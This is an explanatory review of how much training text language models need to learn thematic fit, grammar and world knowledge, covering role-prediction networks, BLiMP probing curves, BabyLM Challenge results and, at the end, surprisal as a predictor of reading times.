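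The researchers test how well "knife" suits the instrument role of "cut" by entering the verb and the role into the network and reading off the probability of "knife". They do this for every item in a set, then calculate the correlation between these probabilities and the average human ratings. The network isn't trained on the ratings, so a high correlation means that it has learned something about thematic fit from predicting words and roles.

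### Better labels or more text?

In an early comparison, a model trained on carefully labelled sentences scored higher than one trained on far more text. Padó, Padó and Erk trained their model on the whole British National Corpus, more than 6 million sentences, using software to find subjects and objects. On 100 of the McRae items, its best correlation was 0.218. Padó, Crocker and Keller had introduced the other model a year earlier in *Modelling Semantic Role Plausibility in Human Sentence Processing*. It was trained on only about 57,000 sentences, with roles marked by linguists, and reached 0.415. But it covered only 56% of the items, against 91% for the model trained on more text, and the two models also worked in different ways.

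Marton and Sayeed (2021), in *Thematic Fit Bits*, kept the network the same and changed the labels. They labelled the 78-million-sentence corpus again with newer software, including a role labeller that scored 86 out of 100 on a standard test where the old one scored 75. Then they trained networks on random samples of up to 20% of the corpus, with three to five runs for each sample size. In this table, each cell gives the result with the old labels and then with the new ones:

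| Share of corpus | Words predicted correctly | Padó | McRae |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.4% / 10.3% | 0.276 / 0.315 | 0.192 / 0.193 |
| 1% | 8.2% / 14.2% | 0.515 / 0.485 | 0.314 / 0.337 |
| 10% | 9.4% / 15.4% | 0.517 / 0.523 | 0.400 / 0.394 |
| 20% | 9.8% / 16.2% | 0.522 / 0.536 | 0.431 / 0.432 |

On the training tasks, better labels improved the network's predictions more than a tenfold increase in text did. The network predicted both words and roles better when trained on 1% of the corpus with the new labels than on 10% with the old ones. The newer software also found more events in the same sentences: 20.2 million in the 10% sample, up from 16.9 million. But the extra events can't be the main reason for the improvement, because the 1% sample with new labels still had only about an eighth as many events as the 10% sample with old ones.

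The new labels made almost no difference to the McRae score with 20% of the corpus, and they raised the Padó score by only 0.014. McRae scores rose with every increase in the sample. On Padó, most of the improvement came between 0.1% and 1% of the corpus. Using twenty times as much text after that raised the score by 0.007 with the old labels and by 0.05 with the new ones. The rarer words in the McRae set are a likely reason for the difference, since word vectors for rare words also kept improving long after those for common words had levelled off.

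Marton and Sayeed found a similar split when they made the role labels more detailed. The basic network distinguishes two main roles and three kinds of modifier. Adding one more role, with 1% of the corpus, raised the Padó score from 0.477 to 0.506 and the McRae score from 0.321 to 0.334. With all the available roles, the network predicted 18.1% of words correctly, more than it did with the basic roles and 20% of the corpus. But the Padó score fell back to 0.483 and the McRae score to 0.321. These differences are small, and Marton and Sayeed warn that thematic-fit scores vary a lot from run to run. Earlier studies had not reported this variation, so some of the improvements they claimed may have been due to chance.

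### From a tenth of the corpus to all of it

Marton and Sayeed didn't have the computing power to train on the full corpus. In *Where's the Learning in Representation Learning for Compositional Semantics*, Muthupari, Halder and colleagues (2022) rewrote the software to run six times as fast and trained on all 201.5 million events in the training set, as well as on random samples of those events. They used the new labels, started the network with GloVe vectors, and adjusted the vectors during training.

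The GloVe vectors gave the network indirect access to billions of words of extra text, but this made little difference. With 1% of the corpus, networks that started from GloVe averaged 0.532 on Padó and 0.328 on McRae, compared with 0.528 and 0.338 for networks that started from random vectors. GloVe had a clear advantage on these two tests only when the researchers kept the word vectors fixed during training. Even 1% of the corpus therefore contained nearly everything useful for these ratings that the network could have taken from GloVe.

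The next table shows the results as the training set grew. Each result is an average over five runs, except for the full corpus, where the researchers had the resources for only two.

| Share of corpus | Roles correct | Words correct | Padó | McRae | Greenberg | Ferretti locations | Ferretti instruments | Bicknell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.5% | 9.9% | 0.299 | 0.186 | 0.170 | 0.089 | 0.037 | 0.491 |
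| 1% | 96.7% | 13.7% | 0.532 | 0.328 | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.290 | 0.544 |
| 10% | 97.0% | 14.4% | 0.557 | 0.399 | 0.541 | 0.341 | 0.377 | 0.591 |
| 20% | 97.0% | 14.5% | 0.524 | 0.371 | 0.525 | 0.319 | 0.385 | 0.581 |
| 40% | 97.0% | 14.4% | 0.366 | 0.383 | 0.547 | 0.333 | 0.366 | 0.575 |
| 100% | 97.1% | 14.4% | 0.338 | 0.373 | 0.534 | 0.274 | 0.342 | 0.609 |

Every score improved up to 10% of the corpus, or about 20 million events. Beyond that, role and word prediction hardly changed, and most of the thematic-fit scores levelled off. Muthupari and colleagues describe a decline on both Padó and McRae from 20% onwards. The Padó score fell by a third between 10% and 40%.

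### How much of the decline is real?

The McRae decline is doubtful, and the results fit a plateau better. The average score fell from 0.399 at 10% of the corpus to 0.371 at 20% because one of the five runs scored 0.203. The other four averaged about 0.413, which is higher than the average at 10%. The score at 40% was 0.383, and its 95% interval overlaps the one at 10%. Marton and Sayeed used a nearly identical network, and their McRae score rose between 10% and 20%.

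The Padó decline is much firmer, even though the 95% interval for the full-corpus result, 0.34 plus or minus 0.73, covers nearly every possible score. Most of that width comes from having only two runs, because the usual formula multiplies the standard error by 12.7 for two runs but by 2.8 for five. The interval implies that the two runs scored about 0.28 and 0.39. Both are far below the 0.557 average at 10% of the corpus, where the standard deviation between runs was only about 0.02.

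The interval is 0.23 to 0.50 at 40%, with five runs, and 0.53 to 0.58 at 10%. A *t* test that allows for the different spreads gives a *p*-value of about 0.02. This is weak evidence by itself, because the drop was the largest on any of six tests and one of them was bound to look worst. Together with the two full-corpus runs, it makes chance an unlikely explanation.

The runs also became less consistent with more data. The standard deviation of their scores on Padó was about 0.02 at 10% of the corpus, 0.04 at 20% and 0.11 at 40%. Some networks trained on 40% must therefore have scored much higher than others, although they differed only in their random starting values and other chance variation in training.

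Part of the problem may be when training stopped. For each run, Muthupari and colleagues kept the version of the network that best predicted roles and words in held-out text. At 20% of the corpus, these versions averaged 0.524 on Padó. Picking the versions with the best Padó scores would have raised the average to 0.586, higher than anything in the table. That figure overstates performance because it comes from choosing versions by their test scores. But the networks did match the ratings better at some point in training than in the versions the researchers kept. The researchers give no such figure for 40% or 100%, so we can't tell whether those runs also peaked before they declined.

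The networks with more text also trained for longer in total. The researchers kept versions that had gone through the 10% sample about ten times, the 20% and 40% samples about six times, and the full corpus about four times. Counting repeats, the networks processed roughly 200 million events with the 10% sample, 240 million with 20%, 480 million with 40% and 800 million with the full corpus. The Padó score held up reasonably well at 10% and 20% but fell at 40%. Either the new text or the extra updates to the network could be responsible. To separate them, someone would have to keep training a network on the 10% sample until it had processed as many events as the 40% network did.

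### What could have caused it?

Muthupari and colleagues suspect that the networks specialise to their corpus, fitting its patterns more closely as the training set grows. The training text comes mostly from British web pages, while the Padó items come largely from the *Wall Street Journal*, where analysts and companies do different things from people on the rest of the web. But the newspaper supplied only the words, and the ratings came from ordinary people, so the explanation depends on whether the corpus differs from their judgments.

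The results on the training tasks count somewhat against this explanation. If the networks had kept fitting the corpus more closely, we would expect them to get better at predicting held-out words from it, but accuracy stayed between 14.4% and 14.5% from a tenth of the corpus onwards. But accuracy depends only on the word the network ranks first. The thematic-fit tests also use the probabilities of much lower-ranked words, which could have changed without affecting accuracy. Held-out perplexity would have been a better check, but the paper doesn't report it.

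The paper's second explanation is that the Padó nouns are common, so even a small part of the corpus contains many examples of them. That could explain why the Padó score rose early and reached a higher level than most of the others, but not why it then fell, since more examples of a common noun should at worst be redundant.

The researchers also checked whether comparing unrelated items caused the drop. A single correlation over all 414 Padó items compares nouns across different verbs, so a small shift in the network's probabilities can reorder many unrelated items. So they calculated a separate correlation for each verb and averaged the results. This raised scores for networks trained on 40% or 100% of the corpus by 5 to 8 points out of 100 and changed scores for smaller samples by 2 or 3 points in either direction. Unrelated comparisons therefore account for some of the drop, but scores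 still fell as the training set grew.

This small network may have run out of capacity. Its word vectors contain 15 million parameters, and it had stopped improving on its training tasks by a tenth of the way through the corpus. Muthupari and colleagues didn't train a larger one. With 1% of the corpus, simplifying the network raised its accuracy at predicting roles from 96.7% to 99.9% but lowered its Padó score from 0.532 to 0.327 and its McRae score from 0.328 to 0.218. The two training tasks are evidently only loosely related to thematic fit. Once the network has learned what it can about thematic fit from them, nothing in its training prevents further updates from lowering the Padó score.

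The researchers favor the hypothesis that people's sense of thematic fit depends on grounding, the connection of words to perception and action, which more text can't supply. The experiment didn't test this, since every network had access only to text. Missing grounding could explain why scores stop short of human agreement, but it doesn't by itself explain why a network scored much lower at 40% of the corpus than at 10%, since it lacked grounding at both points.

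### Events that happen and events that people write about

Even a perfect model of text would differ from the raters in some ways. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) defines plausibility by how likely an event is in the world, not by how often it appears in text, and notes that many plausible events go unrecorded. Writers seldom mention what everyone takes for granted. Sayeed and colleagues make the same point with the example of cutting a cake with a sword. The corpus may contain no example of this, so a model has to infer that it would work from what it has learned about swords and knives.

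Patterns in text can mislead language models. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, gave to pairs of sentences differing in one word. In one pair, either an explorer or a brake gives a car a parking ticket. The first event is strange but possible. The second is impossible, but "brake" is more closely related to cars. The English test had 154 such pairs and the Mandarin test had 57. On comparisons of this kind, no model did better than chance, and many preferred the impossible sentence more than half the time.

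The models did much better when the typical noun was also the related one, such as when rating a doctor as more likely than a stamp to discover a cure. Michaelov and colleagues also followed Pythia models through their training. Accuracy on most comparisons improved with more training, but it never rose above chance when the choice was between a possible, unrelated noun and an impossible, related one. Smaller models often did better on that comparison than larger ones.

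This failure differs from the Padó decline because the Pythia models never learned to make the hardest comparison, while the role-prediction networks scored well and then got worse. But it shows that a model trained on a great deal of text can still rely on which words belong to the same topic, even when the question is who can perform an action. The test also used pretrained models without post-training and measured only sentence probabilities, so it provides little evidence about what a model could work out if asked directly.

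### Large language models on the thematic-fit ratings

Modern language models were trained on thousands of times as much text as the role-prediction networks. In *Uncovering Autoregressive LLM Knowledge of Thematic Fit in Event Representation*, Alshemali, Bauer and Marton (2024) prompted several of them directly to rate how well nouns and verbs fit together. The final version (2026) covers two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and the newer GPT-4.1, and two small open models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion).

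GPT-4 Turbo did best with prompts that led it through the judgment in steps. On three sets of ratings, it reached correlations of 0.69, 0.70 and 0.66, well above the earlier models. But it reached only 0.59 on Padó, the test on which the small networks got worse. Sayeed and colleagues list the same score for a 2015 system that combined two models built by counting words and their grammatical relations.

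GPT-4.1 scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo despite being newer, and the small open models mostly did worse than the older, specialised systems. These results don't form a learning curve, because the four models differ in size, training text and post-training, and OpenAI doesn't publish how much text it used. Prompted answers can also understate what a model has learned, so GPT-4.1 may not have learned less about events. The ratings have also been public for years, so some may have been in the training text.

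#### How high could a score go?

Alshemali and colleagues put the limit set by human agreement between the mid-0.60s and the mid-0.70s. In their 2007 paper, Padó and colleagues assumed a limit of about 0.7, reasoning that a model can't be expected to agree with people better than they agree with each other. By this standard, GPT-4 Turbo has reached the limit on three sets of ratings and is about 0.1 short on the Padó ratings.

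The true ceiling is probably higher, as it was for word similarity, because the models are compared with an average over many raters. If two people typically agree at 0.7 and each Padó item has 21 ratings, the average has a reliability of 0.98 by the Spearman–Brown formula, and one typical person's ratings would correlate with that average at about 0.83.

Sayeed and colleagues offer a more direct measure. The Greenberg set includes 240 items from the McRae set, rated again by new people who answered the differently worded question. The two sets of averages had a Spearman correlation of 0.75, which they propose as a possible upper bound. But a model could exceed 0.75 because both sets contain some noise. If the sets are equally reliable, a model that captured exactly what they have in common would correlate with each at √0.75, or about 0.87. Some of the disagreement also comes from the change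 in wording, and a model could learn to answer one version of the question.

The 0.75 is better read as the score a second group of people would get. GPT-4 Turbo's three best scores are fairly close to it. If a similar figure applies to Padó, GPT-4 Turbo's 0.59 there falls well short, as do the role-prediction networks' scores. In that case, disagreement among raters doesn't explain either plateau.

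#### Newer models

No one seems to have published scores on these ratings for the models of 2026. The closest test is *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), a study of whole events. It used language models to write sets of four sentences that differ only in the agent. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina each catch a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. The four sentences are meant to be clearly plausible, somewhat plausible, somewhat implausible and clearly implausible.

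Eight undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics sorted 120 such sentences into these four categories. They agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.529, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 agreed with them at 0.530, so on this task it was about as good a judge as another person from the same group. GPT-5.1's kappa can't be compared with the Padó correlations, because it measures exact category agreement with individual raters.

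Borderline cases remained hard, and even the best model put only 57% of the somewhat implausible sentences in the right category. Human ratings also varied most on these sentences, so some of the models' errors may reflect disagreement among people about how plausible the sentences are.

Baghel and colleagues also varied how much the six models reasoned before answering. More reasoning generally brought the models closer to the human ratings, without any change to their training text. But only GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people closely enough to pass the main test of whether a model could replace a human rater, and Sonnet passed with its reasoning mode off.

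## How many words must a language model read to learn meaning and world knowledge?

Besides similarity and thematic fit, researchers have tested models on grammar, word roles, the properties of things and everyday facts, using training sets of a million to many billions of words. Models learn much of English grammar from 10 to 100 million words, but with that much text they still score close to chance on some tests of world knowledge.

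### Probes, sentence pairs and fine-tuning

In probing, researchers freeze a trained model and train a small classifier on its internal states. For example, they run "The mechanic fixed the brakes" through the model, take the lists of numbers it computes for "the mechanic" and "fixed", and train the classifier to predict whether the mechanic is the agent. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the states contain information about roles. Some of that success may come from the classifier's own training, so researchers also probe a model with random parameters and compare the results. Even a large difference doesn't prove that the trained model uses the information to predict words.

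A refinement called minimum description length probing also measures how easily the classifier learns the task. It counts the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the model's internal states. The classifier trains on the first 0.1% of the labels and predicts the next 0.1%, then trains on both and predicts the next 0.2%, and so on up to the full set. Each label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave it. A label predicted at 0.5 takes one bit, and one predicted at 0.99 takes about 0.014. The total is low when the classifier can learn the task from a few examples.

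Minimal-pair tests require no extra training of the model. The model receives two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "These books are old" and "These book are old", and gets a point if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Random guessing scores 50%. The best-known test of this kind is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, mostly on English grammar.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on labelled examples of a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It usually adjusts all the parameters, so the final score depends on what the model learned from both pretraining and the labelled examples.

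### From a million words to 30 billion

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) applies all of these methods to versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. Twelve versions learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, three each from 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The paper compares them with the original RoBERTa-base, which learned from about 30 billion words, including news and other web pages.

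The probes covered ten tasks. Three were about syntax, such as naming a word's part of speech. Six were about meaning, including the agent and patient roles used in the thematic-fit studies. The last used Winograd sentences, in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" must be the trophy.

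Zhang and colleagues rescaled each task so that the worst model scored 0 and the best scored 1, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve for the average of all ten tasks reached 90% of its full height before 20 million words. Syntax reached that level at about 10 million, while the semantic tasks were still improving slightly after 100 million. The Winograd score rose substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Description-length probing gave similar curves for everything except Winograd, which its classifiers probably failed to learn.

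Because of the rescaling, "90%" means 90% of the improvement found in the best model tested, usually the one trained on 30 billion words, not 90% of what there is to learn about syntax or word roles. The curves can't show what would happen with a trillion words.

A different probe of the same twelve models indicates that learning syntax takes more text. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) tried to recover the grammatical links between words from distances between a model's internal states. On average, they recovered 56% of the links with 1 million words of training text, 61% with 10 million, 69% with 100 million and 74% with 1 billion, so the last tenfold increase still added more than 4 points.

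The three models trained on a billion words scored between 71% and 77%, although their perplexities were almost the same. On a separate set of sentence tests, one of the models trained on 100 million words did better than all three. These results suggest that, at this scale, training settings can matter as much as ten times more text.

The BLiMP scores need no rescaling, so they give a clearer view of the curve. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for each amount of text, averaged over the three models where there are three:

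| Pairs | 1 million words | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 30 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 58.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| Filler–gap dependencies | 61.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 86.9 |
| Island effects | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | 65.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 86.6 |

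Language models have nearly finished learning agreement between words like "these" and "books" after reading 10 million words. Filler–gap pairs concern sentences like "I know what she bought", in which "what" is the object of a verb that comes later. Island effects are limits on such sentences. For example, English doesn't allow "What did you meet someone who bought?", although its meaning is easy to guess.

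Zhang and colleagues' scores don't support their conclusion that 90% of the possible gains on these two long-distance phenomena came before 100 million words. Between 1 million and 30 billion words, only about 40% of the improvement on islands and 53% of the improvement on filler–gap pairs came before 100 million. The island score rose by another 14 points between 1 billion and 30 billion words. The comparison is imperfect because the 30-billion-word corpus was also more varied, and the 1-million-word models had 45 million parameters while the rest had 125 million.

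The overall BLiMP score therefore has no sharp saturation point in this range. Successive tenfold increases in training text added 13.4, 6.4 and 3.4 points, and further text, up to 30 billion words, added about 2.5 points per tenfold increase. On a graph with a linear word axis, the score would appear to plateau from 100 million words onwards.

Quantifiers are the exception. The model should rate "Nobody ate more than two cookies" above "Nobody ate at least two cookies". With 30 billion words of training text, it scored only 4 points higher on such pairs than with 1 million, and still 17 points below people.

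Scores improved latest with fine-tuning, which was measured on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The tasks included answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, choosing the likelier cause of an event, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. On most of the five, the fitted curve rose fastest after 1 billion words, and only one showed any sign of levelling off at 30 billion.

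Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations. The tasks may depend on common sense, which models also learn late, according to the Winograd curve. Alternatively, the models may encode grammatical and semantic features early but need far more text before they use them.

### How far better training reduces the number of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests whether those amounts can be reduced. It is a yearly competition to train the best model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) describe the first round, held in 2023, in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. They chose the limits to resemble a child's experience. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, so 10 million covers roughly the first two to five years, and 100 million is a little more than most have heard by the age of 12. Participants in the main tracks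 had to use that round's corpus, more than half of which was speech, such as conversations and film subtitles.

From the second round on, participants could choose their own text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-BERT, which learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden ones, won both tracks. The table compares leading entries from the first two rounds with two models trained on much more text. GLUE here means a selection of tasks from the original GLUE and SuperGLUE. Every model except Llama 2 was fine-tuned for these tasks.

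| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, 2023 | 10 million words | 80 | 74 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 10 million words | 81.2 | 76.5 |
| BootBERT, 2023 | 100 million words | 86 | 79 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 100 million words | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | 87 | 79 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 84 |

The best entries trained on 100 million words, about a three-hundredth of RoBERTa-base's training text, nearly matched it on grammar and equalled or beat it on the fine-tuned tasks. This suggests that Zhang and colleagues' models needed billions of words for downstream tasks partly because of how they were trained, though only some of the tasks are the same. The organisers also removed every test item containing a word that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word corpus, which helps models trained on little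 text.

Llama 2 predicts each word from only the words before it, while RoBERTa and ELC-BERT use the words on both sides, so Llama 2's grammar score doesn't mean that it learned less grammar than a model trained on 100 million words. Llama 2 also scored highest on the GLUE tasks, despite having only a few examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

The first round also tested whether models rely on grammatical features when a simpler cue would work. The test fine-tunes a model on examples such as "The big dog barked", labelled 1, and "A dog barked", labelled 0. The label could depend on a grammatical feature (whether there is an adjective) or a surface cue (whether the word "the" appears). New sentences such as "A big dog barked" then show which rule the model learned. The score runs from −1, for always using the surface cue, to 1, for always using the grammatical feature.

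In earlier work, models like RoBERTa needed more than a billion words to score above zero. But ELC-BERT reached 0.47 with 100 million words, compared with 0.24 for RoBERTa-base and 0.26 for Llama 2. More text can therefore make a model use the grammar it has encoded, but a better training method can do this with less text.

#### Reading the same words again

The early winners went through their small corpora many times. Hu and colleagues found that entries that used more computation in training tended to score higher. In 2025, the organisers limited the total number of words a model could process, counting repeats, to 100 million in the small track and 1 billion in the larger one, which allows about ten passes through the corpus. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that they wanted to make training more like a child's experience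 and to reduce the advantage of teams with more computing power.

Scores fell sharply under the new limit on passes through the training text. GPT-BERT had scored 81.2 on BLiMP with 10 million words and 86.1 with 100 million. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports scores of 71.7 and 79.3 for a version retrained within the limit. The unlimited model with 10 million words did better than the limited one with 100 million. The size of the drop is uncertain because the retrained version used a different mix of the two training methods and the organisers had rewritten the evaluation software. But the results show that a figure like "100 million words" is hard to interpret without the number of passes.

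Zhang and colleagues mention a similar result for T5, another family of models. Its developers trained each model on 34 billion tokens in total, and one trained repeatedly on the same set of only about 500 million words did roughly as well on SuperGLUE and other tasks as one trained without repeated text.

The limit still applied in 2026, according to the call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75 as of 6 May. For the 10-million-word track, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries from the public leaderboard on 8 September, with BLiMP scores from 67.1 to 73.1.

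### Properties, facts and changing situations

Since 2024, the challenge has added tests of knowledge and of keeping track of a situation, on which the small models do much worse.

COMPS tests knowledge of the properties of concepts. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "A sparrow has feathers" than to "A trout has feathers". Harder items introduce an invented word, for instance by stating that a wug is a sparrow, and test whether the model then assigns a higher probability to a wug having feathers.

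EWoK, short for Elements of World Knowledge, tests whether the probability a model assigns to a sentence changes correctly with the context. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "The school is south of the bakery" after "The bakery is north of the school" than after "The bakery is south of the school". The items cover spatial, physical and social relations.

The entity-tracking test describes objects being put into numbered boxes, moved and taken out. The model then picks the contents of a box from five options, so guessing scores 20%. The wrong options include what the box held earlier and what is in the next box.

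Gülbahar and colleagues compared GPT-BERT with their own RecursiveGPT, which applies the same layer repeatedly so that it can do more computation without adding parameters. Both designs used the same text and kept to ten passes:

| Test (score from guessing) | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | GPT-BERT, 100 million | RecursiveGPT, 10 million | RecursiveGPT, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (50) | 71.7 | 79.3 | 72.2 | 80.7 |
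| COMPS (50) | 52.8 | 58.3 | 53.3 | 60.3 |
| EWoK (50) | 49.5 | 52.3 | 52.0 | 55.0 |
| Entity tracking (20) | 34.6 | 30.9 | 24.5 | 32.7 |

After training on 10 million words, the models score more than 20 points above chance on grammar but only about 3 points above chance on concept properties (COMPS). With 100 million words, scores rise by 5.5 to 7 points on COMPS and by about 3 points on EWoK, a test of world knowledge.

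Without the limit on passes, GPT-BERT had done somewhat better on EWoK, with 54.6% at 10 million words and 58.4% at 100 million. The 58.4% was the highest score of any entry in 2024, and most of the others were near 50%. Some participants had first reported scores of 60% to 70%, but these were inflated because the scoring software always chose the first option when a model gave both the same probability. Breaking ties at random brought most of the scores down to between 50% and 60%.

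The 2026 entries trained on 10 million words made little progress on tests of knowledge. The ten on the September list scored between 49.8% and 56.1% on EWoK and between 52.1% and 55.4% on COMPS. The entry with the highest overall average had the lowest EWoK score. Yang and colleagues produced it with Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carried out the research, from reading the literature to running the experiments.

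*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) mentions that shortly before the 2026 deadline, the organisers added another test, Global PIQA, with questions about everyday physical actions. Yang and colleagues calculate that guessing would score 37.5% on its mix of two-choice and four-choice questions. The ten entries scored between 36.1% and 40.7%. With only 203 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 3.3 points, so even the best result is consistent with guessing.

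Scores this close to chance can still rise steeply with more text, so they are not plateaus. If EWoK scores kept rising 3 points for each tenfold increase in text, a model like RecursiveGPT would still be below 70% after a trillion words. That extrapolation could be wrong, because Winograd scores stayed low up to a billion words and then climbed.

#### The limits set by the model and the corpus

Model size affects BLiMP and COMPS scores differently. Gülbahar and colleagues trained ordinary language models of 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10, 25, 50 and 100 million words. As the models grew, BLiMP scores flattened early, while COMPS scores kept rising across much of the size range, especially with 50 or 100 million words of text. They suggest that COMPS depends more on remembering which properties go with which concepts, and that extra parameters provide room for this. A small model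 could therefore stop improving on COMPS even when a larger model could learn more from the same text.

Scores rose from 70.1% to 79.7% on BLiMP and from 52.6% to 60.7% on COMPS between the best model trained on 10 million words and the best trained on 100 million. On LAMBADA, the test of supplying a passage's last word, the score rose from 12.5% to 50.0%, counting any answer among the model's top five as correct. LAMBADA is the test closest to the training task, and its scores improved by far the most. The best model for the larger corpus was also much larger, with 1.2 billion parameters instead of 29 million, so the gains aren't due to text alone.

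Hu and colleagues suspect that the BabyLM corpus, which consists largely of conversation, subtitles and writing for children, may not contain the knowledge that EWoK tests. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025) supports this. The researchers used a language model to simplify human-written texts, then trained models of 28 to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified version. Simpler text gave better results on linguistic knowledge, while more complex text gave better results on world knowledge and entity tracking.

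But better-chosen text of the same length doesn't seem to close the gap. When Gülbahar and colleagues replaced the BabyLM corpus with ClimbMix, a mixture of web text assembled for training language models, their best COMPS scores improved by at most 1.6 points, much less than the gain from ten times more text. They didn't run EWoK in this comparison, so a web corpus might help more on that test.

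Entity-tracking scores don't form a usable learning curve at this scale. GPT-BERT scored lower when trained on 100 million words than on 10 million, while RecursiveGPT scored higher. In September 2026, four of the ten leading entries in the small track scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Charpentier and colleagues followed the 2025 entries through training and found that entity-tracking scores in the 100-million-word track started high, fell and then rose again. BLiMP scores rose throughout training in every track, and EWoK scores generally rose too.

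### One saturation point or several?

The curves don't show a single saturation point for semantics, or even for grammar. Models have almost finished learning simple agreement at 10 million words, and their scores on probes for word roles and similar features change little after 100 million. Performance on island effects is still improving at 30 billion. Knowledge of concept properties becomes measurable somewhere between 10 and 100 million words. EWoK scores are only a few points above chance by then, and most of the improvement on the Winograd probe comes after a billion.

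Llama 2, trained on trillions of tokens, scored 84% on the grammar test BLiMP, no better than RoBERTa-base and the best small models. All of them were close to the 88.6% that individual people score. In 2025, some entries trained on 100 million words were again comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Text beyond the first few billion words therefore adds little to the overall BLiMP score, although the average may hide gains on rare constructions.

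The evidence for knowledge and common sense ends earlier. The small reference model discussed in the first section was still improving on everyday physics and science questions at 2 billion tokens, and scores on most SuperGLUE tasks were still rising at 30 billion words. Llama 2 scored higher on GLUE than any small model, but that is a single result from a far larger model. None of these studies tracks one model's scores on COMPS or EWoK through trillions of tokens of training, so they can't show where those scores level off.

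The order in which models learn these skills and facts depends largely on how often the text contains the information they need. Many sentences contain several examples of agreement, while the questions and relative clauses that reveal island effects are much less common. A particular fact about sparrows is rarer still, since writers seldom state what readers already know. Word vectors for rare words likewise needed more text than those for common ones.

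These tests differ in more than frequency. Agreement tends to hold between words close together, and island effects between words far apart, so distance could account for part of the gap. Although "at least" and "more than" are common phrases, the model trained on 30 billion words often chose wrongly between them.

Each sequence of moves in an entity-tracking test is new, so a model can't memorize the answers from any corpus. It has to learn to update earlier information as it reads. Yang and colleagues give the example of a key that someone moves from a drawer to a box. A model can predict most ordinary sentences about keys from the familiar association between keys and drawers. If nearby words are usually enough to predict the next word, training does little to teach the model to track where the key went, however many such sentences the corpus contains.

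## Why do models that have read more predict human reading times less well?

People take longer to read words that are hard to predict, so researchers can check whether the words a language model rates as unlikely are the ones that slow readers down. This test is closer to the training task than any similarity rating, because the model only has to predict text. But in the best-known English study, the models matched readers best after about 2 billion tokens of training, less than 1% of the full run. After that, the match got worse while the models kept getting better at predicting text.

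### From probabilities to reading times

A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to it in context. Suppose that after "She locked the front", a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 to "door", 1/16 to "gate" and 1/1,024 to "drawer". In base 2, their surprisals are 1, 4 and 10 bits. If the software splits a word into several tokens, the word's surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. For example, if "drawer" is split into "draw" at 1/128 and "er" at 1/8, their surprisals of 7 and 3 bits add up to 10. A model's loss is its average surprisal per token, so lower perplexity means lower average surprisal.

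According to surprisal theory, the effort of processing a word increases linearly with its surprisal. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory to papers by John Hale (2001) and Roger Levy (2008).

Researchers usually measure effort as time. In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each word. Eye tracking records where people look and gives several measures for each word. First fixation duration is the length of the first look, and gaze duration is the total time before the eyes first leave the word. Go-past duration also counts any looking back before the reader moves on. Total reading time includes later returns to the word.

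Long words take longer to read whether or not they are predictable, so researchers isolate the effect of surprisal by fitting two regressions to the same reading times. The baseline uses simple properties such as the word's length and its position in the sentence, and the second adds surprisal. A regression's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed times once fitted. The language model's score is the gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal.

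In an ordinary regression with normally distributed errors, the gain is (*n*/2) × ln(*V*₀/*V*₁), where *n* is the number of reading times, and *V*₀ and *V*₁ are the average squared errors without and with surprisal. If surprisal reduces the squared error by 0.5% over 100,000 reading times, the gain is about 250. The same reduction over 50,000 reading times gives about 125, so gains from different datasets can't be compared directly.

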